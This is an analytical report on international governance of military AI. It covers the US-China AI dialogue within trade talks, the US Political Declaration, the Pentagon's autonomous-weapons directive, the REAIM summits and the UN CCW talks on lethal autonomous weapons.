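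But a trade meeting can go ahead without its AI item. If Beijing had canceled a second Geneva meeting in 2024 to show displeasure, reporters would have noticed. He Lifeng could now drop AI from a crowded agenda without any announcement. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might start with easier subjects, such as farm goods, to show results and build trust. That is sensible for trade negotiations, but it would leave AI until last.

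The trade setting also makes it easier to use AI safety as leverage. In 2024 the Americans could say that export controls were not up for negotiation. Almost everything is negotiable in trade talks, so China could offer to cooperate on AI incidents in return for chips, or refuse to cooperate until it gets them. Trump has been open about bargaining with security matters, and Davenport quotes him describing a pending arms package for Taiwan as "a very good negotiating chip". A warning system works best if both sides would use it regardless of their other disputes, and a habit of trading one issue for another makes that less likely.

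Finally, economic officials would not handle an emergency. If a Chinese autonomous aircraft strayed toward an American base, the Treasury would probably be among the last departments to hear about it. Bessent could negotiate the channel and hand it over to a military or intelligence duty office, but neither government has said it plans to do this.

The trade connection probably makes it more likely that senior officials will keep meeting during a dispute over Taiwan or the South China Sea. It does less for the AI dialogue, which those officials have so far treated as a lower priority than tariffs and soybeans. The arrangement also depends heavily on Bessent. If he left and his successor cared only about the trade deficit, the dialogue could lapse as quietly as the Geneva talks did.

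### Chip controls before Shenzhen

The revived talks have faced one dispute of the kind that damaged the first ones. In the days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, and Ng reported "fresh friction" over them as the leaders met. A scandal over the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and an alleged Chinese spy, which Beijing dismissed as a smear, also strained relations. The summit went ahead, and Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power.

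The restrictions continued after the summit. On November 24, Caixin reported that the United States had added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, including one with links to Alibaba.

Xi's decision not to cancel his meeting with Trump is weak evidence that the AI dialogue can now withstand chip controls. He was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies, and canceling would have spoiled his own event. Holding back the smaller AI exchange would have done him less harm, and there is no public sign that it took place. The chip restrictions may have had nothing to do with that, since officials who had run out of time in September could have run out of time again. The evidence would be much stronger if they had announced a session and held it on schedule in the same week as the new restrictions.

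The dialogue has not yet faced a severe diplomatic downturn. It resumed in a year when Trump and Xi met three times, cut tariffs and extended their trade truce, and neither side was canceling military talks to punish the other. The 2024 talks also began while relations were improving, and ended before a crisis tested them.

The talks may face their first test soon, because the trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, about four weeks after Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami. If they let it expire, Bessent and He Lifeng will have to settle a tariff dispute before they can discuss who answers the AI channel.

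## The United States' Political Declaration on military AI

Alongside its talks with Beijing, the United States wrote rules for military AI and asked other governments to adopt them. The State Department released the first version, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at a summit in The Hague on February 16, 2023, less than two weeks after an American warplane shot down the Chinese balloon. More than 50 governments eventually endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia and India did not. The balloon crisis and later quarrels with Beijing did it no visible harm, because it had no rival participants who could withdraw. Its meetings stopped after the American government changed in January 2025.

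### The first version and its revision

Most of the declaration's content came from the Pentagon. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, traces it to the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, its directive on autonomous weapons and a similar set of NATO principles. All three documents allow armed forces to develop and use AI as long as they manage the risks and obey existing law.

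Many governments and campaigners wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons instead. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the American draft "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder.

For more than eight months, no other government publicly endorsed the draft. American diplomats then negotiated the wording with possible endorsers and released a new version that November. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp 2024) found most of the changes minor. For example, endorsers would take "proactive" rather than "deliberate" steps against bias, and would train people to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking.

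Depp also writes that the revision dropped a promise to keep discussing how to carry out the measures. This seems to be a mistake, because the final text contains such a promise. The United States nevertheless stopped organizing those discussions in 2025.

The most important change in the November version was the removal of a passage on nuclear weapons. In February, the State Department had proposed that states adopt, in almost the same words, the human-control pledge that the three Western nuclear powers had made in 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated the passage as the document's main news. According to Depp, many prospective endorsers did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them.

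Austria's record suggests that a government could take this view and still favor human control. Austria endorsed the version of the declaration without the nuclear passage, and two years later it sponsored the General Assembly resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems. That resolution was directed at nuclear powers, whereas the February draft would have committed Austria itself to a rule about how states should use nuclear weapons.

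The United States gave up little by dropping the passage, since its own nuclear policy already included the commitment, and the omission probably helped it recruit endorsers. But the passage was the part of the draft that would have mattered most to a nuclear rival.

### What the endorsing governments promised

The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures, each worded as something states "should" do. To see how the main ones would work, suppose a navy wants an autonomous patrol boat that can fire on small craft.

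- Legal review: before the boat enters service, lawyers check that the navy can use it in line with the laws of war.
- Senior oversight: high-ranking officials supervise its development and deployment, because a mistake could have grave consequences.
- Testing: engineers define what the boat is for, test it rigorously for those tasks and keep testing it throughout its service life. If its software goes on learning at sea, they check that its safety features haven't degraded.
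- Safeguards: the navy prepares for unintended behavior, for example by making sure it can disengage the boat or switch it off.

Governments promise "appropriate safeguards" in the declaration, which mentions deactivating a system only as an example, although summaries often imply a firmer commitment. A navy could therefore send out a boat that it could not recall after losing radio contact, as long as it considered its other safeguards appropriate. Horowitz and Scharre had warned about this kind of system in 2021.

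Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser who helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks, an Army legal adviser who did not, explain several of its drafting choices in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They write that it covers all military uses of AI, including weapons, payroll and promotions, and that a safeguard can be automatic, like the systems that destroy a straying space rocket faster than a person could react. They also stress that only a state's own defense personnel need to be able to audit its systems, so foreign governments get no right to inspect them.

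Endorsers also made six promises about follow-up. The most useful to outsiders is the promise to publish "appropriate information" on how they are carrying out the measures. The declaration sets no deadline or common format, and each government decides what is appropriate.

### Endorsers and absentees

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements in London on November 1, 2023. Steene and Jenks put the number at 32 states, while CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* gives 31, including the United States. The total was 46 less than two weeks later and reached 47 that month, according to the Pentagon news story *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration.

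The trade publication Breaking Defense described the list of endorsing countries as diverse. It included Ukraine, Turkey, Singapore, Malawi and San Marino as well as Japan and Germany. China, Russia, India, Iran, North Korea and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries were missing. India was absent despite years of American efforts to draw it closer on defense. By March 2024, Norway, a NATO ally, had not endorsed the declaration either. Nor had the Philippines, where Depp expected Washington to want to base autonomous systems.

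Israel and Pakistan did not endorse the declaration either, so the only endorsers with nuclear weapons were the United States, Britain and France, which had already made the 2022 pledge together.

China was willing to endorse some statements on military AI, and had signed a more general call to action at the same Hague summit. Analysts quoted in Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options. In October 2023, China also proposed its own global AI initiative, which Shoker and colleagues describe as a response to the American declaration. Pride probably mattered too, because endorsing a text that began as Pentagon policy would have meant accepting American leadership on the subject for little in return.

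### The 2024 plenary

The endorsing states held their first full meeting behind closed doors at the University of Maryland on March 19 and 20, 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries, so at least six of those countries had not endorsed the declaration. The participants planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs.

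A State Department official told Breaking Defense beforehand that Washington wanted the meeting to become an annual event, with other endorsers taking turns hosting. Between plenaries, smaller groups would hold workshops and war games and report back. Delegates would also look at tools such as the Pentagon's online Responsible AI Toolkit. The official said even choosing delegates had been useful, because governments had to work out which of their agencies were responsible for military AI.

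Just before the meeting, Shoker and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal that endorsers exchange the results of safety tests, including exercises in which experts deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If a government had already disclosed a fault that later caused an incident, other governments would have more reason to believe the incident was an accident. The idea is sound, but it would help most between rivals, and no rival of the United States would have received the results.

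### What happened after January 2025

The process stopped with the change of administration, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in early 2026. Under the annual schedule, the second plenary was due around March 2025, but there is no public record of one. The State Department's arms control bureau published the declaration and used to coordinate it, but no government office appears to be doing so now.

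The Trump administration does not seem to have reaffirmed the declaration or formally withdrawn from it, but it has clearly shown its dislike of similar projects. When it voted against the UN's general resolution on military AI in October 2025, it warned of "a global governance regime" that would control American forces. In February 2026 it declined to endorse the text of another international summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). These were separate documents, and rejecting them did not cancel the earlier US endorsement of the declaration.

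The declaration's text is still available from Japan's foreign ministry, and the Pentagon's 2023 news story about it was on an American military website as recently as July 2026. The State Department has moved its Biden-era material to an archive that it no longer updates. The archive includes a July 2024 speech on nuclear decision-making, Bell (2024), *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*. The declaration's own page and list of endorsers are presumably there too. If so, the list would not show any endorsement or withdrawal after the move.

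The declaration still stands, but its meetings have lapsed because the new administration inherited the project from Biden and did not want to run it. The trade war with China cannot explain the lapse, since China never joined the declaration. A later president could revive the project fairly easily, because nobody would have to negotiate a new text.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

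American forces never depended on the declaration for their own rules. For weapons, those rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the department first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

The directive allows such weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either review in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, who had by then joined the Pentagon, explained the two reviews to Breaking Defense when the new version came out.

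Outsiders have always found it hard to tell how well this works. Later in 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). At the time, the United States was asking other governments to publish information about their own practice. Officials can have good reasons for keeping a particular weapon secret, but other states would have learned something even from a yearly count of reviews and waivers.

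The Trump administration has since changed the priorities around the directive. On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon issued three memoranda that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a plan to adopt AI at wartime speed. Just Security found that the Pentagon's new AI strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and permits "any lawful use" of the technology. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Hegseth's instruction to find and eliminate "bureaucratic barriers".

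On June 5, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Officials must then review it every year to keep pace with AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays only lip service to legal protections. But Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memorandum makes commanders at every level personally accountable and that autonomous weapons must still respect the chain of command.

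A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried rewrite could weaken testing and commanders' ability to use their own judgment. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing friendly troops or civilians so that the host country would restrict the use of American bases. Gallego asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory.

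The Pentagon's public answer that month overstated what the existing rule requires. An official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further human intervention. People decide whether to approve and activate the weapon, but nobody has to approve each attack.

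The boundary between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is also getting harder to enforce. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. A commander could lift that restriction in wartime much faster than engineers could build a new weapon.

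The deadline for the update passed on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 rules presumably still apply. On September 30, Hegseth announced a new command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organizing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), though the public had not yet seen the new rules for the weapons it will use.

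Congress may legislate on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported one attempt in July, though the rules need more than a panel's approval to become law.

| Commitment in the declaration | American policy in early December 2026 | Does it still match? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Forces may put AI to "any lawful use" | Yes, on paper |
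| Senior oversight | Two reviews of most autonomous weapons, with waivers | Yes, until the rewrite |
| Rigorous testing | Required for weapons, but under orders to move faster | Unclear |
| Safeguards and switching off | Operators must be able to stop an autonomous weapon | Yes, until the rewrite |
| Publishing information | The directive is public; the Pentagon has refused to discuss individual reviews | Partly |
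| Continued discussions | No known meetings since January 2025 | No |

American policy has not yet clearly broken with the declaration's safety measures, but the declaration itself has had little to do with this. The Pentagon's directive is older, and officials have to follow it whether or not the State Department holds another plenary. If the Pentagon weakens the reviews or the testing rules, the other endorsers will have grounds to complain but no meeting at which to do so.

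### The value of common practice without rivals

Depp, who supports the declaration, concedes that talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior". It is also a poor way to reassure China, whose officials were never in a meeting where they could ask about American practice.

The declaration's defenders reply that careful practice is useful whoever adopts it. Lauren Kahn, quoted by CNAS, called the measures "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to". In 2024 the State Department official argued that poorer countries could learn what to look for before they bought military AI, and that richer ones could improve their own policies by comparing them. Depp adds that allies with similar standards will find it easier to operate together, since a country may refuse to work with autonomous systems it considers unsafe.

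The declaration could arguably also reduce risks between rivals. Ukraine, Japan and South Korea all endorsed it, and each faces a hostile or wary neighbor. If a South Korean drone malfunctioned and fired across the border, North Korea would be unlikely to respond less forcefully because South Korea is not a great power, and the United States could be drawn into the fighting. Better testing by South Korea would lower that risk even if North Korea made no commitments.

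The declaration may have added little to such practice, though. NATO had adopted similar principles two years earlier, so most European endorsers were agreeing to what they had already accepted. Countries with little policy of their own, such as Malawi and Liberia, had the most to gain. They stood to benefit from the workshops, shared tools and contact with more experienced officials, but these lapsed.

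The other endorsers could have carried on without the United States. Four of them had agreed to chair working groups, and the plan called for them to host the plenaries. None appears to have called a meeting since January 2025. The declaration did not provide for a secretariat or for another country to take the lead, and governments unsure of their standing with Trump had little reason to volunteer. Just Security suggested that the summits on military AI, which other countries organize, could take over the practical work.

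## The REAIM summits on responsible military AI

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits might take over this work. The Netherlands and South Korea started them in 2023, and governments have met in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, Spain. The summits have outlasted the American declaration, which lost its sponsor a year before the third meeting. But China endorsed only the first of the summits' three texts, the United States only the first two, and Russia none.

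The host government organizes the drafting of the summit's outcome document with outside advice, including from the UN's disarmament research institute, which has advised successive hosts (UNIDIR, 2026). In A Coruña, ministers were due to finalize the text on the second day while companies, scholars and campaigners attended other sessions. The host then announces which states have endorsed the document. There is no consensus rule, so a government that dislikes the text can't block it, only decline to endorse it. A government that needs more time can endorse it later. Because a host can almost always produce a document, the list of endorsers matters more than the existence of a text.

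### The Hague, February 2023

The first summit grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament, which asked the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). Some 2,000 delegates attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). They came from more than 80 countries, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), said in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. The summit produced a call to action, a much milder measure than a treaty. Hoekstra said in the same speech that more than 60 countries had already endorsed it, while Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* put the number at 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

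The version of the Call to Action released by REAIM (2023) has 25 numbered paragraphs, and in most of them the endorsers recognize, stress or invite something. They come closest to a promise when they say they will "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with military AI. They also invite states to write national strategies and share lessons. The text does not mention nuclear weapons.

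In the text's frankest paragraph, the endorsers admitted that a state may fall behind militarily if it adopts AI too slowly, and may cause harm by accident if it adopts AI before enough testing. Horowitz and Scharre had called this same pressure a race to the bottom, and the endorsers' only answer to it was to exchange more lessons about reducing risk. Human rights experts and academics complained that the text wasn't binding and ignored dangers such as AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

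The United States used the summit to launch its own declaration, and China recommended working through the United Nations. Both still endorsed the Call to Action, which required no concessions from either, 12 days after an American warplane shot down the Chinese balloon.

### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit on September 9 and 10, 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts. Of the 96 countries represented, about 30 did not endorse the result, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives the number of supporters as 61. The United States was one of them. The organizers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according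 to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

The 20-paragraph Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) was more specific than the first text. It named five uses of AI that might deserve special attention: weapons, systems that advise on combat decisions, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It encouraged legal reviews and confidence-building measures, and stated that responsibility can never pass to a machine.

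The fifth paragraph said it was "especially crucial" that people stay in control of every important step in "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording came almost word for word from the pledge that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. The United States had already cut the same commitment from its own declaration because prospective endorsers did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons. The Seoul drafters added that the principle was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". That clause probably helped, since it let governments support human control without seeming to accept the weapons. Endorsers also only had to stress the principle, so states without nuclear weapons were not accepting a rule for themselves.

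### Why China signed the first text and not the second

China sent a delegation to Seoul under Ma Shengkun, a deputy director general in the foreign ministry's arms control department. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports that he urged the major powers to respect one another's security concerns and avoid miscalculation. Western supporters of confidence-building measures make much the same case. The next day a reporter asked the ministry about the summit. The reply, in Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), described China's principles but did not mention the Blueprint or explain why China had declined to endorse it.

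Just Security attributes China's refusal mainly to the sentence on nuclear weapons. Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, was less certain. In APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he suggested that Beijing might fear pressure to reveal more about its nuclear command systems. It might also have wanted to protest American controls on advanced chips, to avoid backing a mostly Western event run by an American ally, or to keep its distance from a proposition that Russia opposed. The Blueprint also contained many other general commitments that could constrain China later.

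Some of these motives cannot explain why China's position changed after The Hague. The United States had imposed its chip controls in October 2022, four months before China endorsed the Call to Action, and that summit's host was also an American ally. The nuclear sentence is the better explanation because it was new in Seoul. Beijing probably objected to the wording or setting there, not to the principle of keeping AI out of launch decisions. Zhao says Chinese nuclear experts have largely supported that principle, and Xi accepted a narrower sentence in Lima two months later.

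The text from the third summit, in A Coruña, left out nuclear weapons, and China still did not endorse it. This suggests that Zhao was right to look beyond the nuclear sentence for an explanation, but the comparison is imperfect. By 2026 the United States was also refusing to endorse, so China no longer risked being the only great power at the summit to do so.

### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain held the third summit on February 4 and 5, 2026. The Spanish Ministry of Defence (2026) reported over 1,000 participants, about half as many as at each of the earlier summits, from some 85 delegations. Only 35 states endorsed the outcome on the day, among them France, Britain, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Three weeks later 40 states had endorsed it, and by July the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45.

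The organizers wanted this text, the Pathways to Action, to turn the earlier principles into practice. In the REAIM document, the endorsers invite governments to:

- name an official in each relevant department to coordinate the responsible use of AI;
- assess the risks of a system before deploying it, and keep the assessment up to date;
- test and, where appropriate, certify each system for defined uses;
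- keep records that allow investigators to trace what went wrong, and set up a way to report incidents.

The text also warns that AI might advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions artificial superintelligence as a possibility.

The paragraph on confidence-building measures is the most useful one for rivals. Under it, states should share information about their policies, oversight and legal review procedures, hold joint tabletop exercises, and explore visits to one another's facilities. They should also consider "crisis-communication arrangements" to keep an accident from escalating. These measures are voluntary, and several apply only where they are consistent with national security. Still, they are more specific than the Blueprint, which had only encouraged such measures in general terms.

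The United States was active at the first two summits but took little part in the third. The closest it has come to an explanation was in October 2025, when it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI sponsored by the summits' founders. According to Just Security, it argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. That objection hardly applies to REAIM, which is not a UN body. But the Trump administration's objections extend beyond the UN. Its defense strategy describes the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction, and the administration would presumably see a voluntary text drafted by middle powers the same way.

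China again sent a deputy head of its arms control department, Li Chijiang, who presented China's idea of "human-centered" military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Russia did not attend.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | More than 80 | 96 | 85 |
| Endorsers | 57 to just over 60 | 61 | 35 on the day, 45 by July |
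| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse |
| Russia | Did not endorse | Not invited | Absent |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds the loss of the nuclear language unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That explains why they would resist a treaty, but not why a sentence that the United States, Britain and France had all endorsed in Seoul was removed. Britain and France had repeated the commitment at the UN only three months before A Coruña. The organizers may have hoped that removing it would bring China back. If so, they gave up the most important sentence in the Blueprint without achieving that.

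### Why fewer governments endorsed the third text

Counting the states that joined later, the number of endorsers fell by about a quarter from the Seoul summit. The drop looked larger in Reuters' report from the summit, which compared 35 endorsers with about 60 at the earlier meetings. Attendance fell much less, so most of the states that no longer endorsed probably still thought the meeting worth attending.

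The timing of the drop in endorsements doesn't fit worsening relations between the United States and China, which RSIS lists as one cause. Both countries endorsed the first text during the balloon crisis, and they were observing a trade truce in February 2026, when endorsements fell. China's refusal to endorse the Seoul text also hadn't lowered the total there.

Strains between Washington and its allies are a more plausible explanation for the fall in endorsements since Seoul. Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that uncertainty over transatlantic relations had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. The summit came just after weeks of alarm in Europe that the United States might annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. Yet Denmark endorsed the text, as did 23 other members of NATO. Besides the United States, the members that did not endorse it were Poland, Slovakia,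 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Four of these seven border Russia and count on American protection, so they plausibly didn't want to irritate Washington. Finland and Norway also border Russia, but both endorsed the text. Even if all seven had signed, the total would have been 52, well short of Seoul's.

The Pathways was also harder to sign than the Call to Action. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. The Call to Action had left defense ministers with little to explain at home, but a minister who endorsed the Pathways might have to tell parliament who the responsible AI official was and whether the army kept the records the document recommended. Governments with small defense ministries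 may have found this especially unappealing. About two-thirds of the 45 endorsers are European, and only four (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) are African.

The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma": all might be safer if everyone accepted limits, but each fears restraining itself while an adversary does not. He pointed to the speed of Russian and Chinese development. But Russia had been outside the process from the start, and China had already refused to endorse the Seoul document. The change since Seoul was that the United States, the strongest military power on the endorsers' own side, had also withdrawn its support.

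That change and the more detailed text probably did the most damage. A government that might once have signed to please Washington no longer had that reason, just as endorsing the document began to require more work. This is partly guesswork, since the countries that attended without endorsing have said little about why. RSIS adds that the summit was originally due in the second half of 2025 and lost momentum because of the delay. It rejects the idea that the UN talks drew support away, on the grounds that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those resolutions themselves. But another government could still have decided that a vote in New York was enough.

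### The work between summits

At the first summit, the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an expert body with a two-year mandate. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, runs its secretariat. The commission held regional meetings, including one in Seoul just after the 2024 summit, and published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. Its members were still promoting their ideas in A Coruña, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Seoul, South Korea*.

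Governments took the easier parts of its advice. By RSIS's count, the Pathways reflect two of the report's five core recommendations, on grounding military AI in law and ethics and on national policies that keep people responsible. They leave out the other three:

- a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons;
- a permanent forum for dialogue;
- a central network of experts to help states build up their knowledge.

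According to RSIS, states were wary of paying for new institutions. Without a permanent forum, however, each summit depends on a government volunteering to host it.

No country had volunteered to host a fourth summit by late February 2026, and there seems to have been no announcement since. The Pathways call on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to continue the work with industry, so the endorsers expected more summits. The first three were 19 and 17 months apart. At that pace the next would fall in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to say that the meetings have lapsed.

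### A forum without the largest powers

The summits have so far continued through the war in Ukraine, the tariff fight of 2025 and a change of government in Washington that stopped the American declaration's meetings. The texts also remain formally in place, since the Pathways build on both earlier documents and neither the United States nor China appears to have renounced what it endorsed. Nobody can say whether the measures would work in a crisis, because the summits have not created a hotline or any other procedure for governments to use in one.

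The forum still has some value as a place to meet. China sent officials of the same rank to Seoul and A Coruña, and Xiao Qian, a scholar from Tsinghua University, spoke on a panel at the third summit, as CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026) reports. Chinese officials can hear how European armed forces test their systems, and Europeans can ask about China's, but neither can question Russia there.

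The loss matters more for the new confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of war only if both sides of a dispute adopt them. Pakistan endorsed the Pathways, but India did not. South Korea, Japan, the Philippines and Ukraine also endorsed them, but the neighbors they worry about did not. The clearest case of two rivals both endorsing them is Greece and Turkey, whose fighter pilots have a long history of dangerous encounters over the Aegean, but those two countries are already allies in NATO.

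## United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

Russia has endorsed none of the REAIM texts, but it still takes part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, along with the United States, China and India. The talks work by consensus, so any of these governments can block a decision. In September 2026, participants agreed on a common description of autonomous weapons and a list of measures for controlling them. In November, Russia and the United States blocked the opening of treaty negotiations based on that list. Three weeks earlier, in a General Assembly committee where no government has a veto, 163 states had voted for negotiations.

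### The convention and its expert group

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its rules are set out in five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. One bans blinding lasers, and the most recent, from 2003, covers explosives left behind after a war. The 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, but not Iran or North Korea.

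The consensus rule applies to procedure as well as substance, so a single delegation can block a mandate for further talks or even the agenda of a meeting.

Diplomats held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then created the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party may take part, and the "experts" are mostly diplomats, military lawyers and officers who speak for their governments, so these are Track 1 talks. The group can act only within its mandate and sends its conclusions back to the parties. They again decide by consensus, so a government that fails to weaken a text in the group can try again at that stage.

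The group has so far agreed on principles, shared terms and regular sessions in which rivals explain how they mean to keep autonomous weapons under control. These are closer to confidence-building measures than to arms control, such as a protocol banning certain weapons.

### From the guiding principles to the 2023 mandate

The group's first substantial result was a set of 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. States agreed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because nobody can hold a machine to account. They also agreed that armies should check whether new weapons are lawful and protect them against hacking and theft.

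The rest of that year's report shrank as the session went on. It lost a warning that biased data could reinforce racial and gender bias, and all guidance on the legal, technological and military topics the experts were supposed to study next, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. Another of the group's accounts of the early talks, *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, blamed the two governments for most of the difficulty, partly because they objected to references to human control. They were already on the same side before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the war cannot be the original cause of the deadlock.

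The experts who met in 2020 and 2021 could not agree on a report. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* (2021) notes that the chair issued a personal summary instead. In December 2021, the parties told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the group's later report (United Nations, 2022).

The first session under this mandate opened on March 7, 2022, eleven days after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda, without which the group could not formally start work. The chair, the Brazilian diplomat Flávio Damico, had delegates continue informally, so they could still discuss the proposals before them, including a list of voluntary good practices from the United States and five allies. Neither Russia nor the governments arming Ukraine walked out. The group met again that July, so the meetings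 continued as relations worsened, although Russia had shown how easily it could disrupt them.

Delegates at the July session cut the conclusions down to a brief outline of the kinds of proposals they had discussed and a few general statements about law and ethics, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 10* (2022). They extended the mandate for another year but could not agree on how long to meet in 2023. Russia insisted on 10 days, while many others wanted 20.

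In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more demanding task, to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" and report to the review conference at the end of 2026. Its new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later called this "a carefully crafted formula" at a briefing (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The careful part was a clause saying that the elements would not prejudge the nature of the instrument, so Austria could help write them in the hope of a treaty while Russia treated them as material for voluntary guidelines.

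### The successive drafts

In den Bosch gave the experts a single document, which diplomats called the rolling text, and revised it after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and two revisions of the opening section from consecutive days in September 2025. The group had ten days of formal meetings a year, and the chair held informal consultations between them.

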